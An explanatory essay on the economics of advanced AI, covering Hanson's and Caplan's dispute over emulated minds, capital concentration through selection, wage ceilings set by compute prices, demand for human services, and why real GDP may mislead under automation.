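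In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems (emulated human brains) arrived. That now looks unlikely, since AI has advanced much faster than brain scanning. His argument about wages applies to any capable worker that is cheap to copy, but the book's many predictions about behavior are specific to ems. For instance, Hanson expects most ems to be married, religious and conscientious because people with those traits tend to be productive.

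### Caplan's test

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, attacked the book on this point. On the blog Econlib (2016), he asked why employers would not simply copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He argued that no standard theory predicts whom employers would copy. In an answer reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, he wrote that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if employers chose such people and treated them as slaves.

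Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan used a random number generator to pick them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, then reviewed them passage by passage in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It. He concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". He agreed that firms could copy their best teams whole and quickly displace weaker rivals, and that people with no assets, charity or government support would probably starve. But he saw no reason for ems to form clans with copies of the same person, as Hanson predicts, since robot-like ems would belong to their owners' teams. He also rejected the forecast that humans' share of wealth would shrink, because in his version humans own the ems, which have no wealth of their own.

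In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted 23 passages and set aside four, including two that he thought Caplan had misread. Caplan had accepted seven of the other 19 and disagreed with 12, which made the book 63 percent wrong by Caplan's marks. Six of those disagreements came from the idea that ems would be like robots. If those six are not counted as errors, the figure falls to 31 percent.

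The test measures how much of a detailed forecast still holds when one premise changes, and Hanson attributes half of the disagreements to that premise. Neither percentage measures accuracy, since no ems exist. Both economists expect competition but disagree about which minds would win it.

Hanson's evidence is that the most productive people today are neither docile nor enslaved, and that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. Caplan's best answer, also on Econlib (2016), is that employers normally cannot tell how much a worker could achieve. With ems, employers could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives and then demand the same performance from all the others. No slave owner could do that, which considerably weakens the historical evidence.

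The forecast of very low pay holds whether ems (brain emulations) are free or enslaved, since either would receive little more than the cost of their hardware. Hanson points out that such low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. The distribution of wealth does depend on the law, however, and Caplan noticed that the law might not last. Ems can run so fast that a hundred of their generations could pass in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within the year would be about 40 percent.

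Caplan dismissed monthly doubling as Hanson's "single craziest claim", citing zoning laws, regulation and natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have made the same objection before farming and before industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the rest. This answers the zoning objection well, since only one place has to change its rules, but is less convincing about mines and power stations, which would also have to expand 4,096-fold in a year. Caplan seems right to doubt monthly doubling, but his own growth forecast is hard to defend if factories can make workers.

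### Who comes to own nearly everything

In their essay on capital, Trammell and Patel also applied selection to wealth. They argued that long after full automation, the capital would belong to those who started richest, saved most, took the right amount of risk and could commit themselves and their heirs to continue.

Suppose two owners begin with equal fortunes that earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests 95 percent of the income and the other 80 percent, so their fortunes grow by 19 and 16 percent a year.

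| Years | Share held by the more patient owner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 200 | 99.4% |

At first the less patient owner spends four times as much as the more patient one. After 54 years the patient owner has become so much richer that he spends more. The less patient owner's fortune grows almost three million-fold in a century, but by then it is a small and shrinking share of the world's wealth.

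Attitudes to risk also matter. Suppose that each year an investment is equally likely to double or to lose 60 percent of its value, an average gain of 20 percent. The table shows the result after 100 years, if the investment doubles in 50 of them, for people who each put a different fixed share of their wealth into it every year and keep the rest in cash.

| Share invested | Good year | Bad year | Wealth after 100 years |
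|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10% | −6% | 5 times |
| 33% | +33% | −20% | 25 times |
| 100% | +100% | −60% | one 70,000th |

Investing a third produces the fastest long-run growth here. This follows the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. People who invest everything have the highest average wealth, but only because a few are extraordinarily lucky. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors close to the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. They do not call the rule the best way to invest, since many people would reasonably accept slower growth for more safety.

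In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), Patel extended the argument to what owners want. Most people lose interest in further wealth once they have enough. People, AI systems or AI-run firms that never do will keep saving and eventually own most of the capital. Patel's current example was Mark Zuckerberg, who could take his fortune out of Meta and spend it but prefers to let the company build data centres. Hanson has used similar reasoning to predict which colonists would spread through space.

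Imas objected that people usually want wealth for comfort and admiration, which is why past tycoons built libraries. He also expected returns to fall as capital became abundant, making saving less attractive. But he accepted that someone who valued accumulation for its own sake would behave as Patel described, and he had no answer to the point that a few such exceptions might be enough. Trammell thought these exceptions already existed, and listed ordinary reasons to accumulate without limit, such as a contest for religious or political influence, or a philanthropist's wish to create as many happy lives as possible. Selection is therefore a reason to expect that future owners will save, but it gives little indication of what they will save for.

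The obvious historical objection is that the Rockefellers' descendants do not own most of the world's wealth. Trammell blames "dissipation shocks", in which heirs squander a fortune or foundations spend it. In the example above, the patient family gains an advantage of about 115 percent every 30 years, so an heir who wastes just over half the fortune once a generation cancels that advantage. With a return of 5 percent instead of 20, wasting a fifth is enough. Patel added that before index funds a family could hardly invest in the whole economy, and a family that missed the few most successful companies fell behind.

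Full automation would weaken these checks. Returns would be higher, people might live much longer, and owners could put their wealth in trusts run by AI systems that would never let an impatient heir spend it. Few people would make new fortunes from work or enterprise once machines did both. The argument is therefore stronger for the future than the historical record suggests, but it still depends on owners keeping their property for centuries, which Kulveit doubts.

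### What could stop selection

A flat tax on income from capital would only slow the process. If a government took half of each owner's returns, the patient one would still hold 80 percent after a century. In this example, an annual tax of 3.2 percent on the larger fortune alone would make the two grow equally fast. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law requires of foundations. A minimum of 4 percent would have the same effect here, though someone who spent 10 percent would still fall behind both owners.

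Collecting such taxes gets harder as returns rise. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. With a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. With a return of 100 percent, it needs at most a year. Selection then applies to governments too, since a country that attracts most of the world's capital could outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it. If governments did manage to cap inequality, Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to the people with the most children, so selection would continue but favor a different trait.

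Agents could also agree not to compete. Hanson accepts that strong worldwide limits on copying could keep ems' wages up, but thinks they would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Very few cheats could defeat the limits. If a billion ems obeyed and one made copies that doubled in number every month, its copies would outnumber the rest after 30 months. Ems might still restrain wage competition somewhat, according to a review of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor, which leaves open whether pay would then be 50 percent above subsistence or only 1 percent. Trammell and Patel have a tenuous hope for a worldwide tax, because AI may be unusually good at monitoring agreements and committing to punish those who break them.

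A single dominant power could end selection. It might be a world government, or an AI system that had defeated its rivals, as Growiec and Prettner fear. It could also arise from selection itself, since an owner with 99.4 percent of all capital may be able to take the rest. That owner could then become wasteful without being displaced by a rival. Scarcity, opportunity cost and budget constraints would still apply, but forecasters would have to know what the owner wanted, because they could no longer infer its behaviour from what survives competition.

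## Will people still be paid to work?

Most people own little capital, so their income in an automated economy would depend heavily on whether anyone still paid for their work. An employer might hire a person because a machine would cost more, or because customers want a person to do the job. Economists disagree about how long either reason will last.

### Comparative advantage

Because of comparative advantage, a worker doesn't have to be better than a machine at anything to have a job. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because an hour he spends on letters is an hour he can't spend on deals.

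In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished with clarifications in 2026), Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that people could still keep well-paid jobs because compute will always be limited. Suppose a unit of compute can do $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of medicine. If there is no spare compute, the AI should do the engineering and the doctor should see the patients, even though the AI is five times as good at medicine. Smith thinks the doctor might even earn more than today, because rich people in a society with an income of $10 million per person would happily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

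He claims only that this outcome is possible. His argument does refute the common belief that people lose their jobs as soon as machines can do them better, but the argument holds only while the AI has more valuable work to do.

### What copying does to pay

The venture capitalist needs a secretary because there is only one of him. If he could make a copy of himself for a few dollars, the copy could do the typing. AI is software, so another copy needs only more chips and electricity.

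Suppose an AI can do a task with 5 cents' worth of compute, and a person needs an hour for it. An employer who cares only about the result will pay the person at most 5 cents an hour. In general:

highest hourly wage = price of compute × compute needed to do an hour of the person's work

In Smith's example, a fifth of a unit of compute can replace an hour of the doctor's work, if "five times as good" means that the AI provides five times as much care. Her highest possible wage then depends on the price of compute:

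| Price of one unit of compute for an hour | Cost of replacing the doctor for an hour | Most she can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200, the value of her work |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| 25 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |

The top row is Smith's case. Engineering firms will pay $2,000 for the compute, so nobody uses it to replace a doctor who costs $200. But at that price suppliers will keep adding compute, as with Hanson's copied accountants, until another unit is worth only what it costs to provide. If that cost is $50, the doctor can earn at most $10.

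Smith answers readers who expect compute to become extremely cheap by arguing that more AI makes society richer, which raises the demand for AI, so the value of its best use keeps rising without limit. This confuses the total value of compute with the value of one more unit. Water is worth an enormous amount in total, but another glass is worth almost nothing where water is plentiful. Smith is right that people would keep a comparative advantage however much compute there was, but as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, they can still suffer mass displacement and a collapse in wages. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which their owners now keep largely for entertainment, and in far smaller numbers than before the car.

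### When scarce compute protects wages

In his 2026 clarifications, Smith says his argument needs a limit on AI that does not also apply to people, and chip production could be one. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that compute is hard to expand even when energy is cheap. Recent prices give him some support. In June 2026, Patel noted that renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out and the world had far more compute.

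The wage ceiling depends not only on the rent on a chip but also on how much compute a task takes, which falls as AI developers write more efficient software. If rents rise by 20 percent while the compute needed for a task halves, the most a person can earn for that task falls by 40 percent. Scarce compute therefore raises the ceiling only when its price rises faster than AI becomes more efficient. This could easily happen for a few years while chip factories can't keep up with demand. It seems much less likely to continue for decades unless governments limit the number of data centres, which Smith now recommends in some form.

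He wants limits because people and AI both need land and energy. A wage of 5 cents an hour would be no hardship if all prices fell at the same rate as wages, which is roughly why total wages never fall below their old level in Restrepo's model. But suppose pay and the prices of automated goods both fall by 99 percent while rents and food prices stay the same. An hour's work then buys as many automated goods as before, but only a hundredth as much housing and food.

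Smith thinks this happened to horses. Their feed became cheaper, but the urban land under their stables and the time people spent looking after them became more valuable for other purposes. He also mentions the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He expects governments to step in before AI's owners outbid people for food, though he thinks they may not need to if chips remain hard to make.

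### Fitting people into machine-speed work

The wage formula assumes that hiring a person costs nothing besides the wage. Patel doubts this. On his podcast, he argued that companies will organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and may communicate in forms people can't read. Including a person would slow the work down and make it less reliable. The formula then needs another term:

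highest wage = cost of the compute saved − cost of fitting the person in

Suppose an automated factory makes $1,000 worth of goods an hour, and a person could take over a step that uses $2 worth of compute an hour. If waiting for her slows the factory by 1 percent, it loses $10 an hour to save $2, so the owner would be better off without her even if she worked for free.

Trammell agreed, and connected the point to the O-ring theory of production, named after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When one bad component can ruin a product, firms avoid unreliable workers even for minor steps. Today this protects people's jobs, because a company may not trust AI with most of a lawyer's work if a single error could ruin the company. Once AI is more reliable than the lawyer, the company would have the same reason to avoid using the lawyer, even for minor steps.

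People shut out of such factories could still work for one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AGI. The law might also keep some of them employed. Imas pointed out that someone has to hold the licence and take responsibility for legal advice, however good the AI is. Trammell thinks all such rules are temporary, because he expects societies with efficient AI-run institutions to outcompete those that insist on human judges and legislators. If he is right, there is little reason to expect people to earn much in the long run from work in which customers care only about the result.

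### Work that customers want a person to do

In the relational sector, customers want a person, so a cheap machine does not limit a person's pay. Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, thinks people picture this sector too narrowly when they use ballerinas as the example. AI might fill in a doctor's insurance forms and call pharmaceutical companies. If patients would still pay more to hear the diagnosis from a person, the doctor's job belongs to the relational sector even if machines do most of the work.

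In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses Starbucks as an example of customers preferring to be served by people. Machines have been able to make its drinks for years, and the company tried running its cafes with more automation and fewer staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Imas expects the same preference in teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He estimates that sectors like these employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That number probably overstates how many jobs depend on human contact, because it includes jobs such as hospital billing, where few patients care whether a person does the work.

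Imas also expects these sectors to grow as people get richer. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes most goods cheap, everyone can afford to spend more like the rich. There is a precedent in farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, although people eat no less. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom Imas cites, attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices.

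Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied similarly to Trammell and Patel's essay on capital, arguing that people will continue to value what other people provide.

### What people pay for human-made things

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this idea with an auction in which people bid real money for physical art prints. Some bidders learned that a person had made the print, and others learned that AI had. The researchers also varied whether the print was the only copy or one of 500.

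A human-made print was worth 44 percent more as the only copy than as one of 500, while an AI-made print was worth only 21 percent more. Making more copies therefore reduced the premium for human work. If a unique human print sold for 50 percent more than a unique AI print, for example, the premium would fall to about 26 percent with 500 copies of each. Imas said on Patel's podcast that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints, but the essay gives the 21 percent figure.

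Imas concludes that buyers regard anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however many copies exist. This is encouraging for workers because the premium is largest where each item takes the most labour. An artist who makes one print for each buyer does far more work per sale than one who makes 500 identical copies.

But people can also satisfy a taste for exclusivity without hiring anyone. In an earlier experiment, Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay about twice as much for the same product once they knew that others, chosen at random, could not have it. In *Alex Imas*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, Imas gave the example of a uniquely exclusive item in a video game, for which a rich player might pay any amount. The player would keep spending, but the item would create almost no work.

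Other studies find that people prefer human work, but it is less clear that they will pay for it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), many experiments show that people like the same painting less, and find it less profound, when they believe AI made it. Explanations include the effort behind a human work and a feeling of connection with its maker. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told some of them that AI had written it. Those readers rated the story lower than the others did, but they spent as much time on it and would pay as much to finish it.

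Goldberg and Lam, whose research Stanford GSB describes, found further evidence of this in a real market. After AI-generated pictures entered an online image marketplace, customers chose them over human-made ones, and the number of human-made images for sale fell dramatically. Imas could fairly reply that someone who needs a picture for a website is buying a commodity. Still, the finding suggests that people's stated dislike of AI work does not reliably predict how they will spend their money.

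### How human services could take over the economy

Trammell disagrees with Imas about the long run, but he has also provided one of the clearest explanations of how Imas could be right. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines people who get satisfaction from two things, machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

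In this example, people can get at most 10 points of satisfaction from machine-made goods, however many they have, and at most one more from human services, so they don't care much about the services. But machines can keep producing more goods while the number of people stays the same. Eventually, doubling the machine-made goods again adds almost no satisfaction, and people would rather have a human service, such as a song.

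Prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers. If L stays at 1, the formula gives the shares in the middle column below. The last column shows the shares if new kinds of machine-made goods appear as fast as output grows and each can provide another 10 points.

| Machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services, no new kinds of goods | Share of spending on human services, new kinds keep pace with output |
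|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

People have the same mild preference for services provided by humans in both columns. They end up spending nearly all their money on one another's work if there are no new goods, and almost none of it if there are enough new goods.

### The Mongolian economist

Trammell thinks the last column is closer to what will happen, and he illustrates this with an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. People there produce horses, cheese and yurts, and a few sing for a living. The economist reasons that people will learn to produce horses and cheese more efficiently and will eventually have enough of both. He expects that a song will always need a singer, however, and concludes that people will end up spending all their money on songs.

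A thousand years later, almost none of the world's spending goes to singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent. The economist wrongly assumed that the list of goods would stay the same. People did get tired of horses, but then they invented cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace. Trammell expects advanced AI to invent new goods faster than people ever did.

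He finds the same pattern within a single market. Coca-Cola can limit the supply of its original drink to whatever amount earns the most money, a stronger position than workers have ever had. But its share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth, because other companies kept introducing new drinks.

Imas replies that singers are a bad example, since the relational sector also includes doctors and teachers. This is a strong objection because spending on health care and education is far larger than spending on performers, and the Mongolian economist would have been much less wrong if he had predicted growth in services that people provide in person. But patients have mostly needed doctors because nothing else could treat them, so past spending doesn't show how much they would pay for the human contact alone.

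Cunningham sides with Trammell and notes that over the past 200 years people replaced the local tailor, musician and furniture-maker with catalogues, recordings and television. Imas thinks they did so because handmade goods were too expensive for most households, and that people may return to handmade goods once the basics cost very little. That is plausible for clothes but less so for music, because even people who could easily afford to hire a pianist every evening mostly listen to recordings.

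Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to produce, as Imas would expect. Yet labour's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because technology has created new uses for capital even faster. Trammell therefore objects to Imas's use of today's billionaires as a guide to how ordinary people will spend in the future. Rich people in the Middle Ages also spent more on performers than the poor did, but their richer descendants found other things to buy.

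### The price of an evening

Human services also take up customers' time, which is why Trammell thinks that wages themselves, not only labour's share of income, could fall to zero. Going to a concert takes an evening as well as money. If AI produced something much more enjoyable to do that evening, people might skip the concert even if it were free. Similarly, Trammell argues that someone who prefers a driverless taxi has no reason to take one with a driver, even if the ride is free.

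He admits that there may be exceptions. People already spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better, and he finds it hard to imagine that people will ever prefer robot football. The argument also seems weaker for care than for entertainment. A sick person who wants company does not have to give up better entertainment to get it, and a nurse can sit with a patient while machines provide the treatment.

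Even a large relational sector might provide few well-paid jobs. If most of the money went to a handful of famous performers, labour's share of income could stay high while typical workers received almost none of it. Nursing and teaching would spread the money more widely, since one nurse can sit with only a limited number of patients.

The sector's size also depends on who has money to spend. Patel pointed out that people spend part of their income on automated goods, and that machines that build other machines don't need to buy anything from people. If half of all income went into building machines, and people spent half of the rest on human services, workers would receive at most a quarter of total income. That share would shrink if the largest owners preferred to reinvest, or if AI systems with no interest in human company owned much of the capital.

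### What nobody has measured

Imas predicts only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, though his examples suggest that it will not fall. On the podcast, he and Trammell agreed that the outcome depends on how fast new automated goods appear compared with how fast people tire of the ones they have. In the example with the formula, when the output of machine-made goods rises tenfold, human services keep their 9 percent share of spending only if the number of kinds of goods roughly triples. The share rises if there are fewer new kinds and falls if there are more.

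Nobody knows the real-world value of that number. Imas complains that economists lack even basic data on how demand responds to prices, and has called for a "Manhattan Project for data". He wants researchers to offer people two versions of the same service, one fully automated and one in which a person does a single task, and measure how much more they would pay for the second. Such studies could show which jobs are relational today. They might also show whether the preference for human involvement fades as people get used to AI, as some expect will happen with therapists.

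They could not measure the other half of the comparison because, as Patel noted, many of the automated goods that matter do not exist yet. The balance can change quickly, as it did in computing. For decades, the production of chips outpaced the discovery of uses for them so much that computing's share of the economy fell, according to work by Jones that Patel cited, even as the number of transistors grew perhaps a trillionfold. Trammell jokingly restates Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. Then AI created a new use for chips, and the price of renting a three-year-old chip rose.

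## Will GDP still measure anything useful?

People's spending choices affect measured growth as well as wages, because statisticians use shares of spending to calculate real GDP. A growth forecast can therefore come true in a world very different from the one the forecaster imagined.

### How statisticians add up growth

Cars, haircuts and aspirin have no common unit. Statisticians measure how fast the quantity of each good grows, then average those growth rates, weighting each good by its share of spending:

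growth of real GDP = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity) over all goods

Suppose output of a good that makes up 1 percent of spending doubles in a year while output of everything else grows by 1 percent. Growth is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 percent, so the doubling adds about as much to growth as the rest of the economy does. If the good's price also halves, the result depends on which year's prices statisticians use. Growth is 2.0 percent at the earlier year's prices and 1.5 percent at the later year's. American statisticians average the two, which gives 1.7 percent.

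Statistical agencies update the weights every year and multiply the annual results together, a method called chain-weighting. Using one year's prices throughout would be simpler, but it can badly distort the total. The physicist Jess Riedel gave an example in the discussion under Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). If a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and factories now make almost 10^21 a year, a year's output of transistors would be worth about 10^24 dollars at 1949 prices, roughly ten billion times what the whole world actually produces. Chain-weighting avoids this because a good loses weight when its price falls faster than its quantity rises.

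### How new goods can lower growth

Trammell's post describes an economy that produces one good and grows by 2 percent a year. AI then automates everything and also makes a new good possible. For 14 years, productivity grows by 30 percent a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the new good until it takes 66/67 of their spending. After that, the new good stops improving, while output of the old one grows by 100 percent a year. GDP growth is then

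100% × 1/67 ≈ 1.5%

which is lower than before AI. Without the new good, GDP would have grown by 100 percent a year, but people would have been worse off.

Riedel replied that this is essentially Baumol's observation that slow-growing industries come to dominate an economy. Trammell largely agreed. But economists who use Baumol's point to predict moderate growth are usually thinking of work that only people can do, and in this example machines do everything.

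The example relies on a new good that stops improving, but the effect doesn't require one. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described how a typical good's share of spending changes over time. At first the good is so expensive that few people buy it. As its price falls, sales rise enough to increase total spending on it. Eventually most people have enough, further price cuts barely raise sales, and the share shrinks, as it has for food.

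Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, turns this into a model. Each good becomes easier to produce at an accelerating pace until, on a certain date, it is free in unlimited quantities. There is always another good that will become free slightly later. If the model's unit of time is a year, its equations imply the following:

| Time until a good becomes free | Share of spending | Annual growth in quantity | Contribution to GDP growth |
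|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 months | 11% | 878% | 100 points |
| 6 to 9 months | 29% | 345% | 100 points |
| 3 to 6 months | 36% | 277% | 100 points |
| Under 3 months | 24% | 424% | 100 points |
| Already free | 0% | unlimited | none |

Output of every good eventually becomes infinite, yet GDP growth stays at 400 percent a year forever because the fastest-growing goods are either too new or too close to free to have much weight in GDP. The 400 percent figure means little, because it depends on the unit of time used in the equations. If the unit were a century, the same equations would give a steady 4 percent a year.

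Trammell's real-life example is the *Canterbury Tales*, which anyone can now open online as many times as they like. These copies add nothing to growth because readers spend their money on new books. He suspects that a similar process helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) also explains steady growth through new goods, which arrive at a constant rate and whose prices and quantities change over time.

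Trammell doesn't expect new goods to keep growth low forever. If machines do everything, his central guess is that growth will peak at a million or more times today's rate, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and machines might copy themselves at least as fast. But he gives a one in four chance that even then growth will peak at no more than about ten times today's rate. He also gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold growth below ten times today's rate. Together, these estimates imply about a one in two chance that growth will ever exceed that rate.

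A government could remove the beaches from this calculation by banning people from renting them. GDP would then grow faster, but people would be worse off. Slow measured growth could also cause MacAskill to lose his bet with Moll, which depends on GDP per person, even if AI transformed the economy as much as he expects.

### Same start, same end, different growth

In the interview, Trammell imagined a second United States that is identical to the real one, atom for atom, in both 1950 and 2025. In this version, the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Total GDP growth over the 75 years could differ between the two countries even if their statisticians made no mistakes.

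For a smaller example, suppose people buy only food and concerts, and food's share of their spending is 1/(1 + number of concerts a year). With one concert a year they spend half their money on food, and with nine they spend a tenth. Over 50 years, food output rises tenfold and concerts rise from one to nine a year.

| What grows first | Effect of more food on GDP | Effect of more concerts on GDP | Total growth | Growth per year |
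|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 3.2 times | 5 times | 15.8 times | 5.7% |
| Concerts | 1.26 times | 5 times | 6.3 times | 3.7% |

People end up with the same amounts of food and concerts in both rows, but food adds more to GDP if it grows while people still spend half their money on it. GDP rises by more than the output of either good when food grows first, and by less than either when concerts grow first.

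*A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) gives a numerical example of three countries that start and finish in identical conditions, but whose statistical agencies would report growth ranging from 2 to 3.5 percent. The distribution of wealth also affects measured growth, because concerts get more weight if the people who love them are rich while the number of concerts is growing.

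Trammell concludes that real GDP is "not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, objected that physicists call work a quantity although it, like real GDP, depends on the path taken. Ho seems right about the word, but nobody can work out the state of an economy from its real GDP, just as nobody can work out where a car is from its mileage.

These problems disappear if preferences meet three conditions:

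- Everyone has the same preferences.
- Those preferences never change.
- They are homothetic, which means that at given prices people divide their spending in the same way however rich they are.

If everyone always spent half their money on food and half on concerts, GDP in the example would rise about 9.5-fold in either order. But real spending shares change with income. A starving person spends almost all their money on food, while a billionaire spends almost none of theirs on it. Economists have understood the problem since the 1970s, but Trammell complains that nearly everyone who studies long-run growth still assumes it away. The problem can also arise over short periods. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2021) uses the Covid-19 crisis to show that real GDP is an unreliable measure of both welfare and production.

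### What no number of horses can buy

Trammell also imagines an economy whose only good is horses, loosely based on the Golden Horde, a Mongol state. Its real GDP doubles whenever the number of horses doubles. With enough horses, its real GDP would exceed any estimate for the modern United States, but its people would still lack antibiotics and telephones. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the real example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously rich banker who died of an infection in 1836.

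Very large growth forecasts are hard to interpret because they don't show what the economy would produce. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year becomes about 700 times as large in 25 years. If it made 700 times as much of everything on sale today, most people in rich countries would run out of uses for the extra goods. The same growth figure would describe a far greater change in their lives if the economy produced cures for ageing.

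More careful measurement would not solve this, although it would fix other errors. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* reports new research on American consumer goods between 1900 and 1990. Consumption of these goods rose 10.3-fold (2.6 percent a year) according to existing price indexes, but 39-fold (4.2 percent a year) after adjusting for better quality. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether such errors could hide an AI boom. They note that official agencies are often slow to include new products, but expect the agencies to measure AI's gains at least as well as they measure growth today.

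### Fifty years of computing

Computing shows how an enormous rise in quantity can have a limited effect on GDP. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in American private business rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

These percentages measure what computers earn for the businesses that own them, so they leave out phones and laptops that people buy for themselves. They still show roughly how much weight computing has in growth. If computing power grows by 40 percent a year, it adds 1.7 percentage points to growth when computing's share is 4.3 percent, but only 1.2 points when that share is 3 percent.

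The rising rent on old chips suggests that AI may be reversing the decline. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis series *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2026), investment rose from an annual rate of $1.31 trillion in early 2025 to $1.56 trillion a year later, an increase of 19 percent. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* put spending on data centres, computers and software at about 3.5 percent of GDP, a record. The 3.5 percent is spending on new equipment, whereas Jones and Tonetti measure the earnings of all computers in use, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

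If computing's share of income rose to 10 percent, the same 40 percent growth in computing power would add 4 points to GDP growth. Measured growth could therefore speed up considerably even if the technology improved no faster than before.

### The case for keeping GDP

Trammell accepts that GDP works well for many comparisons. Someone about to be sent to a random country should almost always hope for one with a high GDP, and someone sent to a random decade should hope for one with a higher GDP. GDP also tracks recessions well, because the range of goods hardly changes in a year or two. He doubts only that GDP can rank possible futures in which people invent different things.

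Riedel defends GDP even for those futures, describing it as a measure of how fast the world is getting what it wants. He expects AGI to make GDP grow rapidly as long as some people have desires with no obvious limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Slow growth would mean that people, or whoever controlled the economy, had very odd preferences. On this view, forecasters could learn more by studying what people want than by guessing which products AI will invent.

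Trammell replied that full automation would probably change which goods people invent as well as how fast they invent them, but that he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the boost to growth from automation. So the disagreement is fairly small. Riedel seems right that rapid growth is the better guess, and Trammell is right that slow growth would not prove that little had changed.

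Some people use GDP to judge a country's productive or military capacity instead of its welfare. This works reasonably well when countries make similar things with similar technology, since a richer country can usually buy more weapons. It could fail badly if AI made one kind of weapon very cheap. Suppose a country spends 1 percent of its income on drones, and their price falls by 99 percent while the number it makes rises a hundredfold. Its GDP rises by less than 5 percent, although its neighbours face a much larger drone force.

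Trammell and Jones also argue that GDP isn't a sound measure even of production. In the example with the new good, the economy that never invents it ends up with the higher GDP, even though it can't produce anything that the other economy can't.

### What could replace it

| Measure | What it tracks | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | The physical scale of the economy | Better products that need less energy |
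| Stock of computing power | How much AI could run | More efficient software, factories and robots, and whether anyone uses the computers well |
| Capital's share along the supply chain | How close a product is to needing no human work | How much of it the economy makes |
| Welfare measures | How well people live | Military power and, if AI systems become consumers, whatever they gain |

Energy use and computing power are physical quantities, so their totals don't depend on the order in which goods appeared. Trammell would use energy to track how fast civilisation uses up the resources available to it. But an economy that wasted half its electricity would score higher on this measure than one that produced the same goods efficiently.

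In the interview, he explained the supply-chain measure with a $5 cup of coffee. Perhaps $1 goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners, and $3 to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. The measure splits each supplier's share in the same way until every dollar is assigned to labour or capital. If capital received everything, production could continue even if everyone on Earth died. For American semiconductors, capital's share is about half and has hardly changed. For drones, a share near 100 percent would be a warning, not visible in GDP, that a government could arm itself without its population's help.

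Welfare measures try to capture living standards more directly. *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2024) measures real consumption as the amount people would have to spend, at one fixed set of prices, to be as well off as they are. This method accounts for rich and poor people buying different things, but no amount of money would buy a modern standard of living at the prices of the horse economy.

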